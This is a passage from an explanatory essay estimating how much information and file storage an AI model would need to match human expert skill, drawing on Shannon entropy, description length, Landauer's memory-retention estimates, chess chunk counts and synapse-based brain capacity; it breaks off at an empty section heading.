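# How many bytes it takes to store expert skill in an AI model

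## What the estimate measures and what must be fixed first

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A trained network differs from an untrained copy of the same program only in those numbers. People who forecast AI therefore sometimes ask how many bytes of parameters a model would need to match a human expert at a task such as chess or medical diagnosis. The number of bytes affects what hardware could run the model and how easily someone could copy it.

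Estimates vary enormously, partly because people use the same words for different measurements. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) cites two well-known figures for the human brain that differ by a factor of 100,000 because they measure different things. The larger, about 10^14 bits, comes from counting synapses and measures how much information the brain has room for. The smaller, about 10^9 bits, is Landauer's 1986 estimate of how much information human memory functionally holds.

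### Bits, entropy and description length

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A two-position switch stores one bit, and N such switches store N bits because they have 2^N possible settings. By this measure, a thing's information content is the number of bits needed to pick it out from the alternatives that were possible beforehand. Naming one square of a chessboard takes 6 bits, since 2^6 = 64. A byte is 8 bits, enough to pick one shade of grey out of 256. A megabyte (MB) is a million bytes, and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion.

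Alternatives are seldom equally likely, and entropy accounts for this. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A fixed-length code needs 2 bits per letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 averages 1.75 bits by giving more common letters shorter codewords. No code can have a lower average, because 1.75 bits is the entropy of the source, the sum of −p log₂ p over the four letters.

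A parameter is a number like w or v in the equation of a straight line, y = wx + v. A network layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million connection weights, each of which is a parameter. In a file, each parameter takes up a fixed number of bits, called the storage precision. *Huff-LLM* (2025) lists 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats as the usual ones for language models. BF16, a common 16-bit format, uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the rough magnitude) and 7 for the finer digits.

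Entropy is an average over everything a source might emit, whereas description length applies to a single object. It is the length in bits of the shortest description anyone has found for that object, given what the reader of the description already has. For example, the first million digits of π fill about 415 kilobytes when stored as arbitrary decimal digits at 3.32 bits each, but a short program can compute them all. Shannon pointed out that nobody needs a channel to send the digits if a machine at the receiving end can compute them.

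Neural networks have description lengths too. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) represents each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 gets a short code and 1117/50,000 gets a long one, even though the second number is smaller. One of the paper's networks predicts strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and its complete description, including its wiring, takes 139 bits, or under 18 bytes. When the researchers let an evolutionary search modify that network without penalizing description length, the resulting networks took between 430 and 600 bits to describe and predicted new strings no better.

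### Required information, capacity and file size

The claim that "the skill takes a gigabyte" can refer to the information the skill requires, the most information a network of a given size could hold, or the size of the file on disk. These quantities can differ by large factors.

Bernstein and Yue measure the information a task requires by counting weight settings. If a network has N possible settings of its weights and K of them perform the task, picking out a working setting takes log N − log K, in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. They count settings that fit a set of training examples without error, but one can also count settings that pass a test. For example, a network with 20 bits of weights has 2^20 settings. If 2^15 of them work, the task requires 5 bits of information, though the file still has 20. Counting parameters therefore overstates the information wherever many settings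 would work. Some of this surplus arises because reordering the hidden units within a layer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. In wide networks, however, Bernstein and Yue show that this symmetry removes only a small part of the total, so most of any saving has to come from elsewhere.

Capacity is the maximum amount of information a system can carry or store. Shannon's teletype has 32 symbols, so it can carry 5 bits per symbol, but he warned that it will not always carry that much because the actual rate depends on the source. Likewise, a network trained on very little data stores little, however large it is. Capacity per parameter is also meaningful only once the precision of the parameters is fixed. Abudy and colleagues observe that a network could in principle encode an entire corpus of text in a single weight with enough digits.

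A model file's size is the number of parameters times the storage precision, regardless of whether the parameters are any good. Compressing the file does not fix this. *LCT* (2026), a paper on lossless compression, reports that random numbers from a standard bell curve carry about 10.5 bits of entropy each when rounded to the 16-bit BF16 format. *ZipServ* (2026) examined the weights of trained language models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, and found that a perfect lossless code would need about 10.6 bits per weight. By this measure, trained weights and random noise are nearly the same, even though the noise can be fully described by the short program and seed that generated it.

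The opposite mistake is to infer a small network from a small amount of information. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* grants that the brain probably stores far less than 10^14 bytes, but argues that this doesn't determine how large an efficient circuit must be, since circuits that run efficiently are "never also efficient in terms of information compression". "Never" is too strong for a claim supported only by examples. Still, the required information sets only a minimum file size, and engineers may have good reasons to make the file much larger.

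### The formula

One line connects the three quantities:

**file size in bytes = (I / c) × b / 8**

Here I is the information in bits, c is the number of bits of information held per parameter, and b is the storage precision in bits per parameter. Dividing I by c gives the number of parameters, multiplying by b gives the file size in bits, and dividing by 8 converts that to bytes.

If I = 10^9 bits, c = 2 and b = 16, the network needs 10^9 / 2 = 500 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they occupy 8 × 10^9 bits, or 1 GB. The information alone would fill 10^9 / 8 bytes, or 125 MB. The file is eight times larger because each parameter takes up 16 bits but holds 2 bits of information. In general, the ratio of file size to information is b / c.

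The file size is proportional to I, so a tenfold error in I makes the file size wrong by the same factor. Halving c doubles the file. Cutting b from 16 to 4 shrinks the file to 250 MB, but only if the parameters still hold 2 bits each after rounding. Both that and the value of c must be found by experiment. However, c can never exceed b, because a parameter written in b bits has at most 2^b distinguishable values.

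The formula also assumes that the parameters hold only the skill. A general language model that plays good chess also stores recipes and French verbs, so its file is larger than the formula gives for chess alone. In addition, c must refer to the same kind of information as I. Applying a value of c measured on memorized facts to judging chess positions assumes that parameters store judgment at the same rate as facts.

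### Which skill, and how well

No one can estimate how much information "medicine" requires until it is defined more precisely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a rule that scores each answer. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score reaches δ.

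People tend to forget to fix the probability distribution over test cases. Testing a chess program from the normal starting position covers a narrow, familiar range of positions, while testing it on arbitrary legal positions covers very different ones and may require information that the first test doesn't. Similarly, answering written exam questions and diagnosing patients who describe their symptoms badly are different tasks for a doctor, even if a hospital would use one word for both.

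The estimator must next fix the expert criterion, which consists of the test, the required score and the aids permitted. Raising the required score can never lower the complexity, since any program that reaches the higher score also reaches the lower one, and near the top the complexity can rise steeply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted Olmo3-32B, an openly published language model, to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the model to 72.2% correct. Reaching 78.4% took a program of around 150 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as large, and even their largest programs did not improve much on that score. An estimator who writes "about 75%" when the real requirement is 80% could therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude.

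The estimate also depends on how skill is scored. Abudy and colleagues note that a model can name the correct next symbol every time while assigning the wrong probabilities. For a job that involves giving probabilities, such as weather forecasting, a test that scores only the outcome the system rates most likely would pass a system that no expert would accept.

These lengths are all upper bounds, since someone may find a shorter program that also works. No general procedure can compute the shortest program for a task.

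### Which aids

A model that can consult reference works has less to store, just as a human expert with the same works has less to remember. If the criterion permits looking up drug doses, the parameters need not contain them. The estimator must then decide whether to count the reference work towards the total. Either rule is defensible, but estimates that use different rules are not comparable.

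Search and long computation raise the same issue less visibly. A program that can run for a week can work out things that one that must answer quickly has to store, as chess programs illustrate well. The definition of "matches an expert" therefore needs to include a time limit.

Ordinary software is an aid too. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of Python programs but leave out the libraries, the ready-made code that those programs call on. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding the whole solution in a library, and say that they did not. The choice of software has a limited effect, because switching from one general-purpose computer to another changes the complexity of every task by at most a fixed number of bits, about the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. That constant is usually negligible compared with a gigabyte, but it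 may account for all of a 545-byte total. In these experiments the Python scripts alone took 260 to 1,047 bytes, depending on the method, so the code makes up much of the shortest totals.

### What the system already holds

The estimate depends most on the choice of what the system holds before the count starts. Theorists account for this with conditional description length. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* defines C(x | y) as the length of the shortest program that produces x when the machine also has y on a separate read-only tape. The contents of that tape don't count toward the length.

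Information the receiver already has can drastically reduce the number of bits that must be sent. If a sender and a receiver have agreed that the message will be one of two books, a single bit is enough to identify it, because the receiver already has both. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out that this holds however complex the two messages are.

Trained networks behave the same way. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a sender, Alice, who wants to pass the labels of a set of examples to a receiver, Bob. She can send the parameters of a good model, followed by the corrections needed to recover the labels from its predictions, so that one part of the message describes the model and the other the data. She can also avoid sending parameters if she and Bob share the unlabelled examples, the network's design, its starting values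 and the training procedure. Alice then sends the labels in batches, coding each batch with the network trained on the earlier ones, and Bob repeats the training as he receives them, so he ends up with the same trained network. The model's share of this message is its total length minus the length the labels would have needed if Bob had started with the trained network.

For language models, the natural choice for the free tape is a base model, which already has general training. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) proposed that the number of values one must tune measures the task's description length relative to the pre-trained model, and that better pre-training should lower it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues expressed this length in bits using SmolLM3, a model of about 3 billion parameters. They compared the model after pre-training,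 the long first phase on general text, with the model after post-training, which adds instructions and worked problems. The table shows their results on GSM8K between two limiting cases.

| What the receiver already holds | What someone still has to send | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and its libraries | all 3 billion parameters at 16 bits, and a short script | about 6 GB | arithmetic |
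| SmolLM3 after pre-training | the program at which scores stop rising (58.4% correct) | about 6.2 GB | Vergara-Browne and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 after post-training | a program beyond which extra length hardly helps (82.8% at best) | about 1.25 kilobytes | Vergara-Browne and colleagues |
| 256 finished expert models | the number of the right one | 1 byte | arithmetic |

The 6.2 GB in the second row is the length of a program that works, but the true conditional length is probably far smaller. The figure is about the size of the whole model, which suggests that the method writes out every parameter afresh. But those new parameters came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 3 × 10^7 bits, or under 4 MB. A program that contained the data and repeated the training exactly would produce the same parameters and be less than a thousandth as long.

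Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that post-training had included GSM8K's training problems. This may account for part of the drop to a kilobyte in the third row. If so, much of the skill was already on the free tape, which the estimate doesn't count.

If the estimate starts from a base model, the formula stays the same, but I stands for the conditional amount and the result is the size of the update to that model. The size of the complete system also includes the base model. Claims that a skill takes a kilobyte and that it takes 6 GB can therefore both be right about the same computer, if the first counts only the update and the second also counts the base model.

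The unconditional amount is much harder to estimate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not attempt it, because they would have to find the shortest program that solves the task without a pre-trained model to start from. Estimates of I that assume no such model have to be indirect, and the oldest method is based on human memory.

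## Estimates from what people retain and know

One way to estimate the size of an expert's skill is to measure how many bits people retain per second of study and multiply by the time they spend studying. Another is to list what an expert knows, estimate how many bits each item takes, and add them up. The two estimates would agree if both were sound, but they can differ by a factor of thousands, and comparing them helps to find the error.

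Little data supports either approach. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) wrote that there had been few attempts to measure the capacity of long-term memory, and that these were mainly computational. The best-known figure still comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research.

### Bits retained per second

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember*, estimated the "functional information content" of human memory, meaning the information people must have kept to do as well as they do on memory tests. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory*, compared the approach to measuring a telephone line that runs from the past to the future. The method measures what goes in and what comes out, without guessing how many bits a synapse can hold.

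Landauer drew on experiments by himself and others in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and snatches of music. The experimenters tested them minutes to days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions that even a vague memory could help answer. An intelligent person can guess many such answers without having seen the material, so Landauer often compared people who had studied it with people who had not, and counted only the difference as memory. He then divided the result by the study time to get bits per second.

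The mathematician Warren Smith reports the numbers for one reading experiment in an unpublished manuscript, *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006). People who had never seen a passage correctly guessed 48% of the words deleted from it, while those who had read it in full beforehand guessed 63%. Landauer took the information retained per word to be log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits. At a reading speed of about three words per second, that comes to 1.2 bits per second.

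Recognition tests need a different conversion to bits. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, explain that Landauer imagined each picture leaving a random code in memory. Someone who has seen 1,000 pictures would then wrongly "recognize" a new one whenever its code matched one of the thousand. This would happen about 62% of the time with 10-bit codes, which have only 1,024 possible values, and about 6% of the time with 14-bit codes. The error rate therefore indicates how long the codes must be. Landauer's range was 10 to 14 bits per item, and later experiments gave similar values of 13.8 bits for adults and 10.4 bits for children aged four and six.

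Landauer estimated that people retain 2.3 bits per second from pictures. His estimates for other kinds of material were between 1 and 3, and Merkle found it remarkable that the rate stayed near 2 whether people were reading, looking or listening.

A person who is awake for 16 hours a day over 70 years has about 1.5 × 10^9 waking seconds. At 2 bits per second, that makes 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or about 370 MB, if nothing is lost. To allow for forgetting, Landauer estimated that people lose about one billionth of what they hold every second. If someone gains r bits per second and loses a fraction λ of the total each second, the amount held after T seconds is

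**(r / λ) × (1 − e^(−λT))**

With r = 2, λ = 10^−9 and T = 1.5 × 10^9, this gives about 1.5 × 10^9 bits, or 1.2 × 10^9 if forgetting continues during sleep. In both cases, forgetting removes roughly half the total and leaves Landauer's well-known estimate of about 10^9 bits, or 125 MB.

### How far to trust the rate

The step from test scores to bits is the weakest part of the reading estimate. As Smith points out, a success rate does not determine an amount of information. If half the words in a passage are certain and the other half could each be any of 64 equally likely words, people will guess right about half the time. Landauer's method would estimate 1 bit per word for this passage, but the true average is 3 bits.

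The same problem affects the comparison between 48% and 63%. If reading the passage raised the chance of guessing every word from 48% to 63%, readers retained 0.4 bits per word. If it instead turned 15 words in every 100 from one-in-a-thousand guesses into certainties, each of those words would be worth about 10 bits, and the average would be 1.5 bits per word. Both cases would produce the same percentages. Smith prefers the higher figure and raises Landauer's lifetime total to about 10^10 bits. This correction is as much of a guess as Landauer's number, but it shows that the method's estimate could vary by a factor of several.

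Another weakness is that the allowance for forgetting assumes a constant loss rate. *100 Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) describes how Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s and measured how much time he saved when relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to a month. His retention dropped quickly and then levelled off, which does not fit a constant rate. At a loss rate of one billionth per second, a person would still have half of what they learned today in 22 years, yet much of what someone can recognize a few minutes after reading it will be gone within the week. Rates taken from tests at short delays therefore probably overstate what lasts. According to Smith, Landauer was uncomfortable with how crude his loss rate was.

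Hunter (1988) criticized the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, which opens with "Landauer's estimate is deeply flawed". Landauer replied in the same journal with a paper whose title states his main distinction, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). A person who remembers 10^9 bits may have room for far more. The figure also leaves out whatever the brain needs to reason with its memories. In 1986 Landauer had already speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has much more hardware than it needs to store them. If he was right, a machine with exactly 125 MB of storage probably would not use its memories as well as a person does.

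Merkle considers Landauer's total accurate only to within an order of magnitude. This is reasonable if the total is taken to measure remembered material of the kinds Landauer tested.

### Throughput and retention

A different rate often cited for human information processing, about 10 bits per second, describes how fast people act. A typist working at 120 words per minute produces about 10 characters per second. English text carries roughly one bit per character because readers can predict much of it, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A speaker at 160 words per minute produces about 13.

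These rates measure how much information passes through a person per second, which is a poor guide to how much the person retains. A typist can copy a page at 10 bits per second and remember none of it an hour later. Fast output also doesn't require much stored knowledge, as the short program for π shows. Multiplying 10 bits per second by years of practice therefore assumes that the learner permanently stores information as fast as a fast typist can produce it.

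That assumption is still useful as a generous case, because even people with exceptional memories seldom take in material that fast. Smith describes Rajan Mahadevan, who once recited 31,811 digits of π and memorized tables of random digits at 0.6 to 2.2 bits per second, with an error rate below 1%. *One Minute Every Moment*, a forum post about working memory, reports that Andrea Muzii memorized a 630-digit number within five minutes, which is about 7 bits per second at 3.32 bits per digit. Both men were memorizing on purpose, and these figures don't measure how much they would have known a year later.

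Estimates based on prodigies can also be badly wrong. A woman known as Elizabeth reportedly memorized a picture of a million random dots with one eye and, hours later, combined it with a second picture shown to the other eye to see a hidden shape. Smith assumes 10 bits per dot and a new permanent image every 15 minutes for 50 years, which gives a memory of 10^13 bits. He admits, however, that the hidden shapes were simple and that she might have described them after memorizing only 1% of the dots. The assumption that she could store such images permanently, day after day, is untested.

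### Ten thousand hours of practice

Applying a retention rate to a single skill requires knowing how long experts practise. The usual figure is 10,000 hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 seconds.

| Bits retained per second | What the rate assumes | Total after 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Landauer's rate for ordinary study | 7.2 × 10^7 bits, or 9 MB |
| 10 | the learner keeps as much as a fast typist puts out | 3.6 × 10^8 bits, or 45 MB |
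| 100 | the learner keeps more than people take in from text or speech | 3.6 × 10^9 bits, or 450 MB |

The last row is deliberately extreme. Its rate of 100 bits per second is higher than the measured rates Smith cites for taking in information by reading (30 to 60 bits per second) or listening to speech (25 to 60).

The 10,000 hours come from a 1993 study of violin students in Berlin by K. Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer. By their own recollection, the best students had practised alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by the age of 20. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) turned this average into a popular rule, although some of the best violinists had practised less. In chess, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) found that players had needed from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours to become masters. At 2 bits per second, these are 2.7 MB and 21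 MB. The number of hours can therefore change the estimate by a factor of about eight, compared with fifty for the rates in the table.

Even the 9 MB figure may overstate the size of the skill. Landauer's rate applies to new material, while a violinist plays the same scales thousands of times, and the thousandth repetition presumably adds much less than the first. The violinist also retains things unrelated to the skill, such as the layout of the practice room. However, the figure could be too low if practice also teaches things that Landauer's tests do not detect.

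The amount in the table is also conditional on what the student already knows, because the student can see, move, count and understand speech before the first lesson. It is therefore closer in size to an update than to a complete model.

### An inventory of English

Mollica and Piantadosi used the other approach, listing what an adult speaker of English has learned and estimating how much information each part contains. To do this, they estimated how uncertain a learner is about each part before acquiring the language and subtracted the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The assumptions are rough, so Mollica and Piantadosi give a lower bound, a best guess and an upper bound for their totals.

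| What the speaker knows | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | about 0.8 million | about 12.5 million | about 41 million |

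In bytes, the totals are about 100 KB, 1.6 MB and 5.1 MB.

**Speech sounds.** English speakers distinguish /b/ from /p/ partly by the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of voicing. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that a learner initially considers any value between −200 and 200 milliseconds equally likely, and that an adult's expectations form a bell curve around the correct value. Narrowing a range by a factor of 32 takes 5 bits. The consonant cues they examined took 3 to 5 bits each, so they allowed 15 bits per consonant, for three cues of 5 bits each. Vowels also took 15 bits each. Fifty speech sounds at 15 bits each make 750 bits.

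**Forms of words.** The estimate assumes a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. A learner who knows only how common each sound is needs 43 bits on average to store a word's form. Predicting each sound from the preceding ones reduces this, and the most detailed model tested brought the average down to 16 bits. Because the average was still falling as the models became more detailed, the estimate uses 10 bits per word. That figure assumes the learner already knows which sounds tend to follow which, and the table has no row for that knowledge.

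**How common words are.** In an experiment, 251 people recruited online saw pairs of words and chose the one they thought was more common. They were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi model this by supposing that people sort words into M equally large frequency classes and make a mistake whenever both words fall into the same class. The error rate, 0.234, then equals 1/M, which gives about four classes, or 2 bits per word. But people guessing between two words in the same class would still be right half the time. Allowing for this leaves about two classes and roughly 1 bit per word, which is Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound. The difference hardly matters, since word frequency makes up less than 1% of the total.

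**Syntax.** They took 111 example sentences from a linguistics textbook, chosen to cover a wide range of constructions, and counted the ways of grouping the words in each. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings. In "Bill met John", the last two words belong together, while in "Jill's sister cried" the first two do. Choosing between the two groupings takes 1 bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so choosing one takes 14 bits. Choosing the right groupings for all 111 sentences takes 697 bits, or 87 bytes.

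That number is surprisingly small. It is enough to pick out the correct groupings for these particular sentences, but a speaker can also group the words of sentences that are not on the list. Whether this ability requires more information depends on what the learner assumed about language from the start. Mollica and Piantadosi doubled the figure for their upper bound in case the textbook had missed many constructions, but the doubling does not account for any extra information needed to handle new sentences.

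**Meanings of words.** This row determines the total. Mollica and Piantadosi treat meanings as regions in a space with many dimensions. Before learning a word, a person knows only that its meaning lies somewhere in the space. Learning the word narrows this to a small region, although a speaker who knows "accordion" may still be unsure whether it covers concertinas. They estimated this narrowing at 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension by comparing distances between near and distant neighbours for 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database of word meanings. At 1 bit per dimension, 300 dimensions and 40,000 words, this row comes to 12 million bits.

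The 300 dimensions come from earlier computer models of word meaning, and the upper bound uses 500 dimensions and 2 bits per dimension. The paper also appears to contain a mathematical error. When a region's width shrinks from R to r in each of N dimensions, the standard formula gives N × log₂(R/r) bits. The paper's formula for many dimensions gives half of that because it omits a square that appears in its one-dimensional formula. Correcting this would raise the best guess for meanings to about 24 million bits, or 3 MB, which is still below the upper bound.

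The lower bound in this row assumes instead that a child is born with 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word goes with which. There are 40,000! ways to match them (40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on), and specifying one takes 553,809 bits, or about 14 bits per word. The best guess, which includes learning the concepts themselves, is 300 bits per word, more than 20 times as much.

Even the upper bound leaves out some of what a fluent speaker needs. The inventory does not include which words tend to occur together, how people use language in context, intonation, the structure of conversations, or the voices and accents of individual speakers. It also excludes facts about the world, because it covers only linguistic knowledge.

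Learning 12.5 million bits in 18 years takes about 1,900 bits per day. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a child could do that in 16 minutes. Children hear language for much longer than that each day, so the two estimates are compatible. This is only a rough check, because an inventory twenty times larger would still take less than six hours of learning a day.

### Chess chunks and their price

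The best-known inventory of expert knowledge comes from chess. In experiments that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973, players looked at a position for a few seconds and tried to rebuild it from memory. Masters did far better than beginners with positions from real games, but lost most of their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and recall each group as a unit.

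Simon and Kevin Gilmartin then wrote a program that recalled chess positions using a store of such patterns, and estimated how many it would need to match a master. The software researcher Matuschak summarizes their estimate as tens of thousands, and people often quote 50,000. Their estimate is an extrapolation from a simulation, since no one has listed the patterns that any master knows.

Converting the count into bytes requires an estimate of each chunk's size. It takes 3.6 bits to specify which of 12 kinds a chess piece is (six types in two colours) and 6 bits to specify which of 64 squares it is on. A group of five pieces therefore takes about 48 bits. At 50 bits each, 50,000 chunks take 2.5 million bits, or about 310 KB.

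That figure covers only what the pattern looks like, not what the master knows about it, such as which side it favours or which move it suggests. Naming a move by its starting and finishing squares would add 12 bits. A full judgment about when the move works might take much more, or very little if a few general principles cover thousands of chunks.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, gave a much larger estimate in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that an expert masters about 10^5 chunks in a field and that each takes about 10^6 bits, for a total of 10^11 bits, or 12.5 GB. He based the number of bits per chunk on his experience building expert systems and pattern-recognition software.

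| Chunks | Bits per chunk | Basis for the price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | position of about five pieces | 310 KB |
| 50,000 | 300 | Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for a word's meaning | 1.9 MB |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Kurzweil's engineering experience | 12.5 GB |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40,000. A factor of 2 comes from the number of chunks, and the remaining factor of 20,000 comes from the storage assumed per chunk. Whether a master knows 50,000 patterns or 100,000 therefore makes little difference to the estimate.

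Retention rates can be used to test estimates of how much storage a skill takes. To acquire Kurzweil's 10^11 bits for one field in 10,000 hours, a person would have to retain about 2,800 bits per second, more than a thousand times Landauer's rate. Kurzweil's total is also about a hundred times Landauer's total for everything a person remembers. Even if Landauer is wrong by a factor of ten, as Smith believes, the two estimates would still be far apart. At the low end, acquiring 2.5 million bits in 10,000 hours requires retaining only 0.07 bits per second. A master who retained 2 bits per second over the same period and stored all of it in 50,000 chunks would have 1,440 bits per chunk, or 9 MB in total.

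Kurzweil's estimate of a million bits per chunk probably reflects the size of working pattern recognizers, not the information they require. Multiplying it by the number of chunks also counts shared parts repeatedly. A system that already detects bishops, open files and pinned pieces can use those detectors for thousands of patterns, so each new pattern needs extra storage only for what is new about it. If each of the 10^5 chunks shared most of its million bits with others, the total would be far below 12.5 GB.

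An estimate can also be too low, most often because the estimator counted the bits needed to name an item but not those needed to define it. Sixteen bits can identify one of 50,000 chess chunks only to someone who already knows all 50,000.

The number of bits per chunk also depends on what one calls a chunk. *One Minute Every Moment* supposes that Muzii held his 630 digits as seven chunks, which would make each about 300 bits. However, memory athletes commonly turn short groups of digits into images. If each image stood for three digits and counted as a chunk, Muzii would have used 210 chunks of about 10 bits each, smaller by a factor of 30.

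### Skills that no one can list

Experts can do much that they cannot put into words. A surgeon, for example, cannot list everything that guides a stitch. If both estimates leave out this tacit skill, the real total could be much larger than either estimate.

The objection is partly right about the retention rate. *Measures of Memory* (Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork, 1988) reviews experiments in which an event changed how people later behaved, although they could neither recall nor recognize it. A recognition test would miss such memories. Some of the tests behind Landauer's figures could detect them, since a reader may fill in a missing word without knowing why it comes to mind. But the figures do not cover movement, and Merkle acknowledges that Landauer never measured the bit rate of learning to ride a bicycle.

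Physical and perceptual skills may also last longer than facts. One man trained for about 70 sessions to find certain unfamiliar shapes in a display. After 22 years and some retraining, he still found them markedly faster than new shapes of the same kind. Landauer's allowance for forgetting may therefore be too large for such skills, but removing it would only double the lifetime total. Tacit learning would change an estimate by orders of magnitude only if it added information much faster than the tests detected. Reaching 450 MB in 10,000 hours would take 100 bits per second, and experiments have neither shown nor ruled out that people retain that much from practice.

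The inventory method works better here because it can include knowledge that people cannot state. Few English speakers could say how many milliseconds separate /b/ from /p/, yet Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how many bits that knowledge takes. They needed only a range of possible values and a measurement of how finely a skilled listener distinguishes them. The same method could work for movements. Suppose a surgeon has mastered 10,000 movements, each with 50 adjustable quantities such as angle and pressure, and practice narrows each quantity by a factor of 32, which is 5 bits. The total is 10,000 × 50 × 5 = 2.5 million bits, or about 310 KB. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that fine control of many movements need not take much storage.

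A surgeon adjusts each movement to the tissue, which makes the total hard to estimate. If every movement needed separate settings for 1,000 situations, the total would rise to 310 MB. If a few rules linked the feel of the tissue to the right pressure, most of that increase would disappear. Someone watching the surgeon can't easily tell which is closer to the truth. Mollica and Piantadosi faced the same problem and left out how people use language in context, because no one has described the alternatives precisely enough to count them.

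How much this matters depends on the expert criterion. An estimate for a written medical exam can ignore manual skills such as stitching, but it must still include tacit judgment about symptoms. An estimate for a surgical robot must include both. Where no one can list the alternatives or measure the rate of learning, the best available figure is an upper bound, the most a brain could have stored.

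## Upper limits from the brain and the genome

Many neuroscientists think the brain stores what it learns mainly in its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Synapses vary in strength, and that strength can hold information much as a model's parameter does. Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits each can hold gives the brain's storage capacity. The genome separately limits how much information a person can inherit.

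### Bits per synapse

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) measured how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. It used electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, from three rats. In a few places, the same fibre from one neuron formed two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference between them should show how imprecise the brain's adjustments are. Bartol and colleagues compared the volumes of the small bulbs on which the synapses sit, because volume correlates closely with strength.

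In 17 such pairs the two volumes were nearly identical, typically differing from their average by about 8%. Across all the synapses, the largest bulb had 60 times the volume of the smallest. If each size is about 17% larger than the one before, an observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, and about 26 sizes fit into the range. Since log₂ 26 is 4.7, each synapse can hold about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

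An adult human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. At 4.7 bits each, they could hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or 59 terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes each). Other estimates use different synapse counts or different numbers of bits per synapse. *Lost in translation* cites a common estimate of one bit per synapse. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* starts with 5 to 10 bits per synapse, which cover both the synapse's strength and which neurons it connects, then divides by 10 to allow for redundancy. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) uses 4.7 bits per synapse, 86 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses per neuron.

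| Estimate | Synapses | Bits per synapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in translation* | 10^14 | 1 | 12.5 TB |
| Bartol and colleagues' bits, with 10^14 synapses | 10^14 | 4.7 | 59 TB |
| *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* | 10^15 | 1 | 125 TB |
| *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* | 6 × 10^14 | 4.7 | 350 TB |

None of these totals is a strict maximum. Bartol and colleagues describe 4.7 bits as a lower bound because better measurements might reveal finer differences. Their sample also came from only one region of the rat brain. The totals are still far larger than Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits for what people remember.

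Much of that gap exists because a synapse count measures how much a brain could store. *Lost in translation* describes its figure of 10^14 bits as a prenatal estimate, so the same multiplication gives 12.5 TB for a brain that has not yet learned any words. The brain may also be unable to use everything its synapses could hold. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could recover all the information in their states. The brain has to retrieve it through neurons firing, and a single signal reveals little about a synapse's exact strength. New memories also overwrite old ones when synapses have a limited number of strengths, as Barrett and van Rossum (2008) explain in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*.

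### How much an adult stores

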